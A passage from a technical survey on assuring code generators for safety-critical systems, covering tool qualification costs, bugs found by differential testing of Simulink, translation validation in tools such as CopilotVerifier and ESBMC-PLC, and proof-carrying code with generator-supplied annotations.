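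| Qualification package | The maker developed and tested the generator under strict rules | That this work caught every error that could affect this model |
| Code inspector's report | A second tool found that the C matches the block | The inspector and its reading of the model |
| Machine-checkable proof of the translation | The C limits the output as the model does, for every permitted input | The proof checker and the formal definitions of both languages |

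The inspector, a form of translation validation, comes closest to a proof because it examines each generated program and not just the generator. But it gives customers a verdict without a derivation that another tool could check, so anyone who doubts the inspector has to repeat the comparison of model and code.

Some tools supply stronger evidence. CopilotVerifier, the checker for the monitoring language Copilot, compares each generated C program with its specification. Taft and colleagues cite a Lustre code generator that researchers can prove correct, and ClawZ, which translates part of Simulink into the mathematical notation Z so that a prover can check the generated code against the translation. These tools cover languages or subsets much smaller than full Simulink.

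### The case for a qualified generator

Makers of qualified generators argue that examining the tool thoroughly once can replace much of the checking of its output. In *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation*, an AdaCore white paper, Taft writes that a project with a TQL-1 generator need not review and test the source code as a separate product, so the team can concentrate on the model and the finished application. Ansys likewise advertises KCG as working "without the need for code verification". Taft reports that Collins Aerospace is saving thousands of hours on software for its Perigon flight computer, but he does not give the basis for that figure.

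The argument is reasonable, because a generator that hundreds of engineers have used and assessors have examined is probably more reliable than a programmer translating diagrams by hand. But the project must still verify the compiled program and use the generator correctly.

In *Code Generation for Safety-Critical Systems*, which draws on projects with DaimlerChrysler and a car supplier, Fey and Stürmer (2008) warn that unsuitable modelling or a faulty configuration can produce wrong code even from a generator that has been proved correct. KCG, for example, needs a C type for each basic type in the model, and customers may replace the defaults in a configuration file. If they choose an integer type with too few bits, the program can overflow as the tank alarm did. Scade models can also call handwritten C functions, which the generator does not control. A proof of the translation would have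 the same gaps unless it covered the configuration and the handwritten functions.

Qualification also ties a project to one version of the tool. Taft describes companies that freeze each project on the version they qualified for it and end up with a mixture of old releases. These projects don't receive later bug fixes unless the company pays to qualify the tool again. AdaCore addresses this with a company-wide licence and an annual update to the qualification evidence.

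According to Taft, AdaCore's research found that six in ten companies in high-integrity software either translate their models by hand or run further tools on the generator's output. Qualifying the generator gives no assurance about later changes to that output. Similarly, Denney and Fischer write in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software*, a paper on NASA flight software, that when users modify or configure a generator themselves, engineers still have to test and certify the resulting code in full.

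### What qualification costs

Taft and colleagues estimate hundreds of hours per thousand lines of tool code. As an illustration, a generator of 100,000 lines would take about 12 person-years at 200 hours per thousand lines, 18 at 300, and 29 at 500. At the 300-hour rate, the total is 30,000 hours, and their figure of five million dollars works out to roughly $167 an hour.

One project can rarely justify that expense. Suppose a qualified generator saves 60 hours of review and testing for every thousand lines it generates. Its users would have to generate 500,000 lines to save the 30,000 hours. Makers therefore have a reason to do most of the work once and sell the evidence to many customers.

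Testing a generator takes a lot of work, partly because the generator runs in stages. Each stage rewrites the model into an internal form closer to code. To test one stage by itself, engineers must build an example of the internal form it takes as input and then inspect the form it produces. They must also test many cases. A gain block only multiplies a signal by a constant, but the signal may be a single number, a vector or a matrix. Simulink has eight integer types, seven rounding modes and a choice between wrapping and clamping on overflow. Even if the input, constant and output all share one type, the block has 336 integer variants.

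AdaCore reduced the testing effort by building the tests into QGen. Its engineers run complete models through the generator and monitor each stage. For example, when a stage receives a gain block, a monitor records it, and a check then tests whether the stage's output multiplies the right signal by the right constant. The results show which checks failed and which requirements no test model has exercised. The engineers derive the requirements and checks from a formal description of each block and its variants, so they don't have to write every case by hand.

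These checks resemble translation validation because they compare a stage's input with its output. However, AdaCore runs them on its own test models to support the case for the tool, so they do not give customers a proof about their own programs.

### Rules that give proof little value

A maker that proved its generator correct would still have to test it. Taft and colleagues wrote in 2016 that under DO-178C the only practical way to qualify a tool was largely through testing. Each project must also run tests to show that the tool works in that project's environment, even if a proof exists. The proof would therefore add work beyond the 18 person-years, and the maker could expect little certification credit for it.

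They also describe a "common mode" concern. If the same people develop the specification, the program and the proof together, one misunderstanding can enter all three. Suppose the developers believe a delay block starts at zero when it should start at a user-set value. They could write that mistake into both the specification and the generator, and the proof would still succeed. Tests written by someone else might expose it.

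SCADE is the best evidence that incentives matter. The language has a formal definition and decades of academic research behind it, so a missing definition cannot explain why its maker qualified the KCG code generator by testing, as Taft and colleagues report. DO-333 allows credit for proof, but a company that already has TQL-1 qualification has little commercial reason to add a proof.

The difficulty of proving a code generator correct is a weaker explanation, because its maker could check each output instead, as CopilotVerifier's developers did with modest effort. Denney and Fischer do consider it generally too laborious to verify a generator formally. Chowdhury, Mohian and colleagues judged in *Automatically Finding Bugs in a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain* (2018) that formal verification did not yet scale to commercial toolchains with millions of lines of code.

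### A language without a complete definition

A more basic obstacle is that Simulink's documentation does not fully define how a model behaves. Chowdhury and colleagues found no complete, up-to-date formal specification of Simulink, only informal and partly formal descriptions. A proof that the C code behaves as the model does needs an exact definition of the model's behavior.

Ishii and colleagues set Simulink's block for multiplication and division to compute 1 ÷ 3 × 12 with 8-bit integers. It gave 4. Ordinary integer arithmetic gives 0, because it works from left to right and rounds 1 ÷ 3 down to 0. But when they set the block to compute 1 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 and round down, it gave 0, the same as ordinary integer arithmetic. They suspect that Simulink uses more precise numbers internally and rounds only at the end, but they had to infer this from the block's behaviour. A code generator that followed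 the ordinary rule would produce C whose results differed from the simulation's.

This obstacle makes a proof for all of Simulink impractical for outsiders, but they can still attempt one for a subset. Ishii and colleagues wrote precise definitions for ten types of block, and AdaCore developed a formal notation to describe the variants of the blocks that QGen supports. MathWorks could publish such definitions more easily than either, because it can consult the simulator's source code.

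### Optimised code and trade secrets

Optimisation makes generated code harder to match with its model. Denney and Fischer give an example from spacecraft navigation software that they analysed for NASA. The model computes the Mach number, which is speed divided by the local speed of sound. In the C generated by Real-Time Workshop, a MathWorks product, this one division is spread over almost 400 lines:

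| Line | What the code does |
|---|---|
| 247 | Looks up the speed of sound at the current altitude |
| 438–453 | Copies the three components of velocity in a loop |
| 455 | Computes the speed and stores it in a variable named `sin_theta` |
| 563 | Divides the speed by the speed of sound |
| 624 | Copies the result to the output |

The generator had reused the variable `sin_theta` from another calculation, so its name has nothing to do with speed and would mislead a reviewer who relied on names. KCG has a milder version of this problem. Ansys states that the structure of KCG's code reflects the data-flow parts of the model only if the user has not chosen to expand or optimise them.

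Optimisation makes a proof harder to produce, but not impossible. Developers can make the generator record each transformation, such as the reuse of a variable, as it happens. An independent checker could then follow the record from the division in the model to the five places in the C code. Someone working only from the finished code must reconstruct those steps, as Denney and Fischer did with patterns for typical pieces of generated code.

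Trade secrecy keeps outsiders from doing this work for the maker. Denney and Fischer note that testing or qualifying a generator can require detailed knowledge of transformations that its maker often keeps private. Secrecy does not explain why makers have not done the work themselves. A maker could supply evidence about one translation without releasing the generator's source code, although the evidence might reveal some of its methods.

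### Faults that random models exposed

The lack of a complete definition also makes bugs harder to find, because testers do not always know which output is correct. Researchers avoid this problem with differential testing, in which they run one model in several ways, or several models that should behave identically, and investigate any difference in the results.

Chowdhury and colleagues collected 391 public Simulink models with about 145,000 blocks and used them to make their random model generator, SLforge, produce more realistic designs. They then ran each random model in different simulation modes, some of which generate code internally, and compared the blocks' outputs. They also changed models in ways that should not affect the result for a given input. In about five months they reported 12 bugs, and MathWorks confirmed ten, of which eight were new. The same general technique has found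 more than a thousand bugs in C compilers.

Later work focused on altering models without changing their results. In *SLEMI*, Chowdhury, Shrestha and colleagues found nine bugs that MathWorks confirmed, compared with two found by SLforge. A thesis on the whole line of research, *Automated Testing of a Commercial Cyber-Physical System Development Tool Chain*, reports 21 distinct confirmed bugs.

*SLGPT* (2021) used a language model to write Simulink files directly. When trained on open-source Simulink models, the language model produced 14 files that crashed Simulink. Thirteen of them crashed the R2020b release, although the older R2018b had rejected them as invalid. MathWorks did not accept these crashes as a bug, because neither its editor nor its standard programming interface could have created such files. That is a fair defence for everyday use, but it would not help a customer whose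 file had become corrupted.

Most of this work tested simulation, whereas Jiang and colleagues tested the generation of embedded code. They tried both plain back-to-back tests and regrouping blocks into subsystems. The plain tests revealed 60 mismatches in 1,248 random models, while regrouping revealed 102 from 888 starting models in the same two weeks. Neither number is a count of bugs, because several mismatches can have the same cause and the researchers ignored relative differences below 0.1 per cent.

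Their comparison matters for a car project because the workflow behind Embedded Coder's certification includes back-to-back tests. These tests catch generator faults, but rearranging the same blocks exposed more. A team that tests one version of its model could miss a fault that appears after a colleague groups the blocks into subsystems, so it should repeat the tests after such a change. None of these studies tested TargetLink, KCG or QGen, so they cannot show which generator has the fewest faults.

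### Does the prover read the same model as the simulator?

A proof tool that interprets a model differently from Simulink might "prove" a property the model doesn't have, and even a flawless code generator couldn't preserve that property. Ishii and colleagues looked for this problem in Simulink Design Verifier with two rounds of their 2,168 single-block tests.

They first ran each model in Simulink with fixed inputs, recorded the outputs, and tried to confirm them with the prover. The prover succeeded in 94 per cent of cases in the R2020b release and 96 per cent in R2025b. Nearly all the failures in R2025b involved results that reached infinity. The tool displayed a message that it did not support such numbers, so an engineer would know that the proof had failed.

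The researchers then replaced some exact inputs with ranges, such as "at most 10.1", and loosened some of the expected outputs in the same way. This time they compared the prover's verdicts with those of their own model checker, which represents each number bit by bit. The two agreed in 80 per cent of cases for R2020b and 90 per cent for R2025b. In the newer release, the 227 cases without agreement broke down as follows:

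| Result from Simulink Design Verifier R2025b | Cases | Would an engineer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| No answer within 300 seconds | 104 | Yes |
| "Undecided" | 22 | Yes |
| "Valid", although a run that reached infinity violated the property | 101 | No |

The older release gave only 57 of these false "valid" results. Many of the cases that R2025b got wrong had been inconclusive in R2020b, so the newer prover returned more definite results, but some harmless inconclusive results became wrong ones. A higher rate of completed proofs does not by itself show that a prover has become safer to rely on.

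Agreement was complete for blocks that output a constant, take an absolute value or apply simple logic. It was lower for blocks that store values between steps: 88 per cent for the delay block, 83 per cent for the unit delay and 46 per cent for the discrete integrator, which adds up its input over time. Timeouts account for much of the integrator's poor result. Controllers make heavy use of blocks that store values, so a high average over all block types can overstate the agreement for controllers.

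The researchers' own checker matched Simulink in all 2,168 tests with fixed inputs, but only because they had kept correcting it until it did, so the result does not show how it would perform on other blocks. The false "valid" results are more convincing because the researchers examined the failed cases by hand and traced these results to how the prover treats infinity.

SCADE's debugger runs the code that KCG generates, so engineers see how that code behaves. SCADE's Design Verifier uses a separate proof engine, which could still disagree with the code. For a Simulink model, an engineer can compensate for the prover's treatment of infinity by using another analysis to show that no value becomes infinite.

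## Checking each generated program against its model

An engineer who can't get a proof from a code generator's maker that the generator is correct can still use translation validation, in which a separate tool tries to prove after each run that the generated C code behaves as the model does. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed this method in *Translation Validation* (1998). They argued that proving a translator correct tends to freeze its design, because even a minor revision means redoing the proof. A validation tool doesn't depend on how the translator works, because it looks only at the input and output of each run.

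Their design splits the work between two programs. The first, an analyser, compares the source with the target. If they match, it writes out a detailed proof, and if they don't, it produces a run on which they differ. The second, a much simpler program, checks the proof to guard against errors in the analyser's reasoning.

### Two programs that move in step

To compare a model with the C code generated from it, the tool first has to translate both into the same form. Pnueli and colleagues turn each into a transition system, which consists of variables, a condition on their starting values, and a rule relating their values before and after each step.

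The example is a countdown program that reads a number such as 3, outputs 3, 2 and 1 on successive steps, and only then reads another number. In the source language, Signal, each step is a single event, but the generated C code needs several statements to read, compute, output and store. Partway through these statements, the C variables may not match any state of the source program. The tool therefore compares the two programs at one chosen point in the loop, where each C variable holds the same value as its counterpart in the source.

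A mapping *f* turns each state of the C program into a state of the model, leaving inputs and outputs unchanged. The proof then has two main parts:

- **Base case:** if *c* is a starting state of the C program, *f*(*c*) is a starting state of the model.
- **Step case:** if the C program can go from *c* to *c′*, the model can go from *f*(*c*) to *f*(*c′*).

The initial states match, and each step from a matching pair of states leads to another matching pair, so by induction the states match throughout runs of any length. Every behaviour of the C program is therefore a behaviour of the model, as semantic preservation requires.

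The step case can fail on states that the program never reaches. The tool excludes these states by adding an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. It then proves the step case only for states that satisfy the invariant. No algorithm can find a suitable mapping and invariant for every pair of programs. Pnueli and colleagues could generate both automatically because their code generator always produces the same kind of loop.

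Many current tools pass the remaining formulas to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, bits and arrays has a solution. To prove a formula, the tool uses the solver to search for values that make it false. Any such values are a counterexample, and if none exist, the formula is true for all values.

### A thermostat, one step at a time

NASA and the software company Galois used this approach in CopilotVerifier, which checks the C generated from Copilot monitors. A Copilot program computes with streams, which are endless sequences with one value per time step. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* gives the example of a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It turns the heating on when the average is below 18 °C and off when it is above 21 °C. The sensor sends a whole number from 0 to 255, representing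 temperatures from −50 °C to 100 °C. The stream of temperatures begins with five values of 19.5, so the program has something to average before any readings arrive.

C cannot store an endless stream, so the generated program keeps five values in a ring buffer, an array with an index that points to the oldest value. Each call to `step` compares the average with the two limits, overwrites the oldest value with the new one and advances the index. After slot 4, the index returns to slot 0. Suppose the first two readings are 150 and 95, which represent 38.2 °C and 5.9 °C.

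| Call | Average checked | Trigger | Value stored | Slots 0 to 4 afterwards | Index afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | None | 38.2 | 38.2, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 23.2 | Heating off | 5.9 | 38.2, 5.9, 19.5, 19.5, 19.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 20.5 | None | Third reading | 38.2, 5.9, third reading, 19.5, 19.5 | 3 |

`step` checks the average before it stores a new value, so the reading of 38.2 does not affect the heating until the second call, which turns it off. The reading of 5.9 then lowers the average to 20.5, so the third call does not change the heating.

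At time step *n*, the model averages stream elements *n* to *n* + 4. The stream and the buffer correspond if

stream element *n* + *i* = buffer slot (*index* + *i*) mod 5, for *i* = 0 to 4.

After two calls, for instance, stream elements 2 to 6 are 19.5, 19.5, 19.5, 38.2 and 5.9. Reading the buffer from slot 2 and wrapping around gives the same five values.

The base case has five goals, one for each slot, and each says that the stream and the buffer both start with 19.5.

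The step case must cover all temperatures, so the verifier uses symbols *x*₀ to *x*₄ to stand for any five values. It assumes that the stream and the buffer both hold them in the order given above, then runs one step of the model and one of the C code with a new value, *x*₅. The model now uses *x*₁ to *x*₅. The C code has written *x*₅ over *x*₀ and advanced the index, so reading the buffer from the new index also gives *x*₁ to *x*₅, and the correspondence holds again.

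Suppose a faulty code generator advanced the index before storing the new value. The base case would still succeed, because the buffer starts out correct. The step case would fail, because *x*₅ would overwrite *x*₁ instead of *x*₀.

The step case for the thermostat has 44 goals:

| Goals | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 10 | The stream and the buffer hold equal values after the step, with two goals for each of the five values |
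| 30 | Every access to the buffer stays inside the array |
| 4 | Each of the two triggers fires under the same conditions in both versions and passes on the same average |

A sample log in the paper counts only 14 step goals, which equals the number of equality and trigger goals without the array checks.

This kind of correspondence is called a bisimulation. Whenever either program takes a step, the other can take a matching step, and the resulting states correspond again. The 1998 method requires only that the model can match each step of the C program. In Copilot, the current state and input determine the next state in both the model and the C program, so one set of proof goals covers both directions.

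### Overflow in the generated code

CopilotVerifier uses the Clang compiler to translate the C into LLVM bitcode, an intermediate form between C and machine instructions. Crucible, a library from Galois, then runs the bitcode on symbols instead of numbers to produce formulas. For each operation that might be undefined, Crucible also produces a condition under which the operation is safe.

For a signed 32-bit integer `x`, the addition `x + 42` is safe only if `x` is at most 2,147,483,605, because the largest such integer is 2,147,483,647. The paper's limit is ten too high and would allow ten values that overflow.

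By default, the proof fails if any input could cause an undefined operation. An engineer who knows that the surrounding program keeps `x` small can declare this as a property, which the verifier then assumes.

In another mode, the verifier proves only that the C performs an undefined operation on the same inputs as the Copilot program. This helps find translation errors in a monitor that can overflow. But to carry a model-level property over to the C, a team must show separately that the monitor never overflows.

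### Faults found and monitors flown

The developers ran CopilotVerifier on the examples in Copilot's own test suite and found faults in the code generator. They cite eight bug reports: two about unsafe memory access, four about incorrect C and two about differences in meaning between Copilot and C. One of the last two concerned `signum`, which gives the sign of a number. Copilot defines the `signum` of zero as 0, but the generated C returned 1. The developers have fixed all eight faults.

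At least two of the reports describe C that would not compile, so an ordinary build would have exposed those faults. The memory faults are stronger evidence for the method, because Copilot's developers already used randomised testing and think it would probably have missed some of them.

The verifier has 1,854 lines of code, and the developers added 871 lines to an existing library that translates Copilot programs into formulas. They finished the project in just under a year. It took so little work partly because Crucible and the solvers already existed and Copilot is a small language, so these figures are a poor guide to how much work a checker for Simulink would take.

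NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked in this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. Besides the proof, the team used randomised tests and measurements to show that running time and memory use stayed within bounds, and more randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash.

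The developers also checked a monitor that warns when a drone comes too close to another aircraft. The monitor stores nothing from earlier steps, so the only substantial goal was to prove that the model and the C code raise the warning under the same conditions. The solver proved this in less than a second.

### What a successful check leaves to trust

The collision monitor relies heavily on floating-point arithmetic. By default, CopilotVerifier treats floating-point operations as uninterpreted functions, which means the solver assumes only that the same operation on the same numbers gives the same result. The solver can confirm that the model and the C code apply the same operations in the same order, but it cannot determine whether a divisor might be zero.

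Under this treatment, the order of additions matters. Both versions of the thermostat add the five temperatures from oldest to newest. C code that added them in slot order would fail the check, and rounding could make its average slightly different. Some failures are false alarms, however. If the programmer writes the thermostat's scale factor as a division of two constant streams, 150 and 255, the model contains a division. Clang calculates the quotient at compile time, even with optimisation off, and the solver cannot prove that the division equals the resulting constant.

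Another setting makes the solver use the actual rules of floating-point arithmetic, but the verifier then stops if it encounters a function such as sine. The default setting treats sine as the same unknown function in both the model and the program, so the check would miss a difference between two sine routines, like the one Jiang and colleagues found in code generated from Simulink.

Missing invariants cause other false alarms. In one example in the paper, an index that alternates between 1 and 0 selects an element from a two-element array. The step case starts from arbitrary values, so the solver may set the index to 7 and report an access outside the array. The user can state that the index is always below 2, but the verifier assumes such statements without proving them, so a false one could hide a real fault.

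The verifier also requires unoptimised code. At higher optimisation levels, Clang may replace a one-element array with a plain variable, and the verifier would no longer find the buffer it needs. A team can still optimise the version it installs, but it must then trust the optimiser. Even without optimisation, the proof extends only to LLVM bitcode and doesn't cover object code generation or linking.

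A successful check also depends on the following:

- Clang translates the C into bitcode correctly.
- Crucible models LLVM correctly, and the extended Copilot library models Copilot correctly. The developers have no robust way to test the latter, apart from careful engineering and comparison with Copilot's interpreter.
- The handwritten functions that respond to triggers don't overwrite the monitor's memory.
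- The solver's answers are right. The paper describes no small program that checks them, unlike the 1998 design. But the verifier can print every goal with its formula and works with four solvers, so an assessor could repeat the proof with a different one.

### Translating the C back into the modelling language

In *From Event-B to Verified C via HLL*, Ge, Dieumegard and colleagues (2016) rely less on any single tool. They start with Event-B, a notation in which engineers refine an abstract model in stages and prove each stage consistent with the one before. They then translate the final model into HLL, a dataflow language similar to Lustre, and generate C from the HLL. To check the C, they translate it back into HLL and compare the two HLL versions.

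Two programs called expanders reduce these versions to formulas that contain only true and false values. Different teams wrote the expanders in different programming languages, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. Another tool combines the results into the single question of whether any sequence of inputs could make the outputs differ. A model checker tries to prove that none can, and a separate tool checks the proof. Systerel, which makes the tools, develops the combining tool and the proof checker to the highest integrity levels.

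Ge and colleagues tested the method on software that keeps small rovers from colliding, mainly by slowing them down. The program had 1,200 lines of generated C and 600 lines of handwritten C, and the equivalence proof took three seconds. The method can cover both because the comparison doesn't depend on where the code came from, whereas a proof of the code generator wouldn't cover the handwritten part. The researchers had simplified the model to avoid floating-point numbers. They also had to leave out code that only reads values from outside the program, because the model describes what the environment does to those values and the C has no matching calculation.

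The check on the earlier translation, from Event-B to HLL, is weaker. Event-B doesn't specify which event comes first when several are possible, but a program needs a definite order, so the HLL version fixes one. The researchers then prove the Event-B invariants again on the HLL version, along with further properties such as the absence of deadlock. This establishes property preservation only for the chosen properties, so a translation error that violated none of them would go unnoticed.

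### Planting a fault to test the check

Many factory controllers run ladder diagrams, which represent a program as a circuit of electrical relays. In *ESBMC-PLC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) translate these diagrams into a loop that their model checker, ESBMC, can analyse. The controller runs different code, such as the C that MATIEC generates from the same diagram. If the two translations disagree, a property that ESBMC proves may not hold for the code the controller runs. Ishii and colleagues found a similar risk in Simulink's prover.

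Engineers could avoid this risk by analysing MATIEC's C directly, but proofs about the C are much harder to complete. With a limit of 120 seconds per program, ESBMC proved 127 benchmark programs safe using its own loop, but only two of them using the C. MATIEC's C has a flag for each variable that can force the variable to keep a fixed value. The programs never set these flags, but ESBMC's proof method has to allow for them being set. When the researchers added the missing facts by hand, ESBMC proved 117 of the 125 programs on which the C analysis had reached no answer. Proving a property on a simple model and then validating the translation can therefore take less work than proving it on generated code.

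To validate the translation, Dantas and colleagues give the loop and the C code the same inputs and the same arbitrary stored values, run each for one scan (a single pass through the program), and use a solver to check whether any of the compared variables can differ. If the solver finds no difference, the two agree, unless the query was badly built, for example with assumptions that contradict each other and leave no cases to examine. To catch such queries, they repeat each one after reversing one true-or-false result in the MATIEC version. If the query is sound, the solver must then find a difference.

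| | Benchmark programs | Programs from GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 229 | 413 |
| Refused by the translator | 5 | 298 |
| No difference found | 210 | 104 |
| Difference found | 13 | 0 |
| Check could not be completed | 1 | 11 |
| Planted fault detected | 223 of 223 | 104 of 104 |

All 13 differences arose because the ESBMC translator ignored the "enable" input that some blocks have. MATIEC skips a block when this input is off. The GitHub result is encouraging because the researchers had not written those programs. However, most were teaching or hobby projects, and the median program that passed had only six contacts, coils and blocks in total.

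Detecting a reversed output shows that the query can detect a difference, but the fault is too crude to show that it would catch subtle errors. The query covers only one scan, with timers and counters in their initial state, so it would miss a difference that appears only after a timer has started. It would also miss an error that MATIEC and the translator share.

The researchers list 17 defects or groups of defects that they found while developing the translator. Translation validation exposed three of them, including the use of 32 bits for integers that have 16 bits on the controller. Six of the 17 could have led ESBMC to prove a false property. Translation validation exposed none of these six, which the researchers found with other methods, such as code audits and comparison with another implementation. One kind of check is therefore not a substitute for the others.

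### A checker that shared the translator's mistake

*Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (Kubavat, 2026) describes a checker that compared chip designs in SystemVerilog with the C++ generated from them for simulation. The checker passed two wrong programs because it interpreted the C++ by SystemVerilog's rules.

One of the wrong programs averaged two 8-bit numbers. If both are 255, their sum is 510. The chip keeps only eight bits of the sum, which leaves 254, and halves this to get 127. The generated C++ kept the whole sum and returned 255, which is the true average but not what the chip computes. The checker treated the C++ as if it also dropped the extra bit, so it reported that the two agreed. Kubavat found the error only after compiling the C++ and comparing its results with those of an independent simulator.

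Kubavat then rebuilt the checker to meet two requirements. It must interpret the generated code by the rules of that code's own language, including those on undefined behaviour, and it must build its reference version from the source without using any of the translator's code. In a test with deliberately altered programs, 17 gave wrong results in simulation, and the new checker accepted none of them. However, every alteration changed a type conversion, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of error.

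The new checker only partly follows the second rule, because it still reads SystemVerilog with the same front end as the translator. Simulation exposed three faults in that front end that the proof could not detect.

### When to check each run and when to prove the translator

Checking each run works well when outsiders cannot inspect the translator or when it changes often. In another paper titled *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel studied two industrial code generators of more than 20,000 lines each, which applied over 100 optimisation rules and were under constant development. They considered it impractical to prove either generator correct, so they built a single checker, which worked for both because both followed the same definition of correct code. They used it on a turbine controller with 6,000 lines of Signal and more than 1,000 variables.

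The method is easiest to automate when each pass through the C code corresponds to one step of the model and contains no inner loops. Code generators for languages such as Lustre typically produce code like this. The method can also handle optimised code. In *Validating the Translation of an Industrial Optimizing Compiler*, Gordin, Leviathan and Pnueli compare loop-free C with optimised machine code by reducing each to a single function from the state before a step to the state after it. A similar checker could check the translation from C to object code, for which CopilotVerifier relies on Clang.

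Industrial users have also adopted per-program checks. Framatome, for example, checks the C generated from its diagrams for nuclear reactor protection systems. A tool described in Rockwell Automation's *Compiler Verification* disassembles the compiled code for a safety controller, converts it and the source to a common file format, and reports any differences. This comparison doesn't prove anything about behaviour, and it doesn't cover sequential function charts, one of the controller's programming languages.

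Proving the translator is more attractive when a company will compile many programs from a stable, fully defined language. A verified compiler covers every program it accepts, whereas a checker may fail on a correct program because the solver runs out of time or an invariant is missing. Engineers may discover the failure only after finishing the model, and CopilotVerifier's developers suggest rewriting the model in such cases. A proof assistant can also handle floating-point calculations that an automatic solver cannot. But the initial proof takes far more work, and changes to the translator can require changes to the proof.

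Gaps in Simulink's documentation hinder both approaches. The two can also be combined. CompCert, for example, checks the output of some of its compilation passes on each run, using validators with machine-checked proofs of correctness. If a validator accepts the result, the user has the same guarantee as if the pass itself had been proved correct, but the compiler has to stop if the validator rejects it.

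## Generating code together with a proof of its properties

Translation validation compares generated code with its model. A code generator can instead deliver each program with a proof that the code has certain properties, such as never reading outside an array. The customer checks the proof against the code, without needing the model or having to trust the generator.

### Code that arrives with its own proof

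Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed this idea for packet filters, small programs that select network messages for an application. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a stray memory access there can crash the whole machine. They called their solution proof-carrying code. It works in four steps, which Necula sets out in *Proof-Carrying Code*:

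1. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy. It lists the operations the program may perform, the conditions that hold when it starts and the conditions that must hold when it finishes.
2. The producer compiles the program and adds an invariant to each loop.
3. From the code and the invariants, the producer computes a verification condition, a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof.
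4. The consumer computes the formula again from the code received and checks every step of the proof.

Necula's example is hand-optimised machine code that adds up the numbers in a list. Its loop invariant is that one register holds a well-formed list and another holds an integer. The proof shows that the invariant is true before the first pass, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies every memory access is legal.

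Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The kernel took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a packet filter once, and the filter then ran without any safety checks to slow it down. Finding the proof took 5 to 10 seconds, according to Lee (1996), and sometimes the prover could not continue until the programmer supplied a missing fact about arithmetic. The consumer has to trust only the policy and a small checker, and the checker would also be easier to qualify as a tool than a whole code generator.

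If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check normally fails. In the rare cases where it succeeds, the altered program is still safe. "Safe" means only that the program obeys the policy, so a filter that discarded every message would also pass.

### Annotations from the generator's templates

Loop invariants are the hard part of such proofs, because a tool given only finished code must infer what each loop is for. But the developers of a code generator knew the purpose of each loop when they wrote its template. In *Certifiable Program Generation*, Denney and Fischer used this knowledge in two NASA generators. AutoBayes generates data analysis programs, and AutoFilter generates programs that estimate quantities such as a spacecraft's orientation from noisy sensor readings.

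The code templates also contain annotation templates, so the generator fills in both together. The annotations include preconditions, which must hold before a piece of code runs, and postconditions, which must hold after it. In one example, a first loop fills an array `a`, and a second loop uses each `a[i]` as an index into another array, `b`, which has *m* elements. The second loop is safe only if every `a[i]` lies between 1 and *m*. The template for the first loop therefore adds the invariant that all elements filled so far lie in that range, and the postcondition that all elements do. A separate pass carries this postcondition forward to the second loop, provided that nothing in between changes `a`.

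A wrong annotation can't make an unsafe program pass. The prover cannot show that the loop maintains an invariant that is too strong, and it cannot derive the safety of the array accesses from one that is too weak. The customer therefore doesn't have to trust the theorem prover or the two generators, which together have about 100,000 lines of code. The trusted base consists of the safety policy, the program that computes the verification conditions, the mathematical facts supplied to the prover, and the proof checker.

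Denney and Fischer tested the method on four generated programs of 431 to 1,039 lines. Two were for spacecraft, including part of the attitude control of NASA's Deep Space One probe, and two analysed Hubble images. The table shows the combined results of the four programs for each property.

| Property | Programs | Formulas to prove | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every array access stays within bounds | 4 | 26 | 0 |
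| The program sets every variable before using it | 4 | 582 | 0 |
| The program uses every sensor reading it receives | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Certain matrices are symmetric | 2 | 1,345 | 0 |
| The elements of certain arrays add up to 1 | 1 | 14 | 0 |

The two failures were genuine violations caused by the specification, not the generator. The specification declared a vector that the program did not fully use. Proving any one property of a program took at most 14 minutes. However, the annotations were long. For the longest program, those about setting variables before use took 1,615 lines, more than the program itself.

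Extending the generator also took a lot of work. Someone had to study the generated code, find the template behind each fragment and write a matching annotation template, then repeat this for each new property. Denney and Fischer's next tool, AutoCert, infers the annotations from typical patterns in the finished code, such as the loops that multiply two matrices. It requires no changes to the generator, so it works for commercial generators whose internals are secret. *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* describes their use of it on code from Real-Time Workshop for NASA's Constellation spacecraft programme.

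Some of the properties concerned coordinate frames. A program might receive a velocity as three numbers measured north, east and down, and output it as three numbers measured from the centre of the Earth. Both have the same type in C, so a compiler can't detect if the program mixes them up. AutoCert finds the code that converts one into the other and proves that it matches the textbook formula, assuming the inputs are in the frames the engineer declared.

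Denney and Fischer warn that verifying selected properties with an opaque tool only means trusting the verifier instead of the generator. AutoCert therefore also writes a report in English that links each requirement to the relevant code and formulas. In *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code*, Basir (2010) turned the proofs into safety cases, which are structured arguments that show the assumptions behind each proof. Both methods cover the source code but not the machine code compiled from it.

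### A stability proof inside the C code

Control engineers often have a useful proof before any code exists. They can prove that a controller's state, the values it stores from one step to the next, never leaves a certain region. For a linear controller, this region can be an ellipsoid, the set of states *x* for which *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1, where *P* is a suitable matrix. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) defines credible autocoding as translating a model and its proofs into code annotated with those proofs.

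Take a controller with two state variables and no input:

new *x*₁ = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.4*x*₂

new *x*₂ = −0.4*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

The proposed invariant is *x*₁² + *x*₂² ≤ 1, so the ellipsoid is a circle of radius 1. Squaring the two new values and adding them gives

(0.25 + 0.16)*x*₁² + (0.4 − 0.4)*x*₁*x*₂ + (0.16 + 0.25)*x*₂² = 0.41(*x*₁² + *x*₂²).

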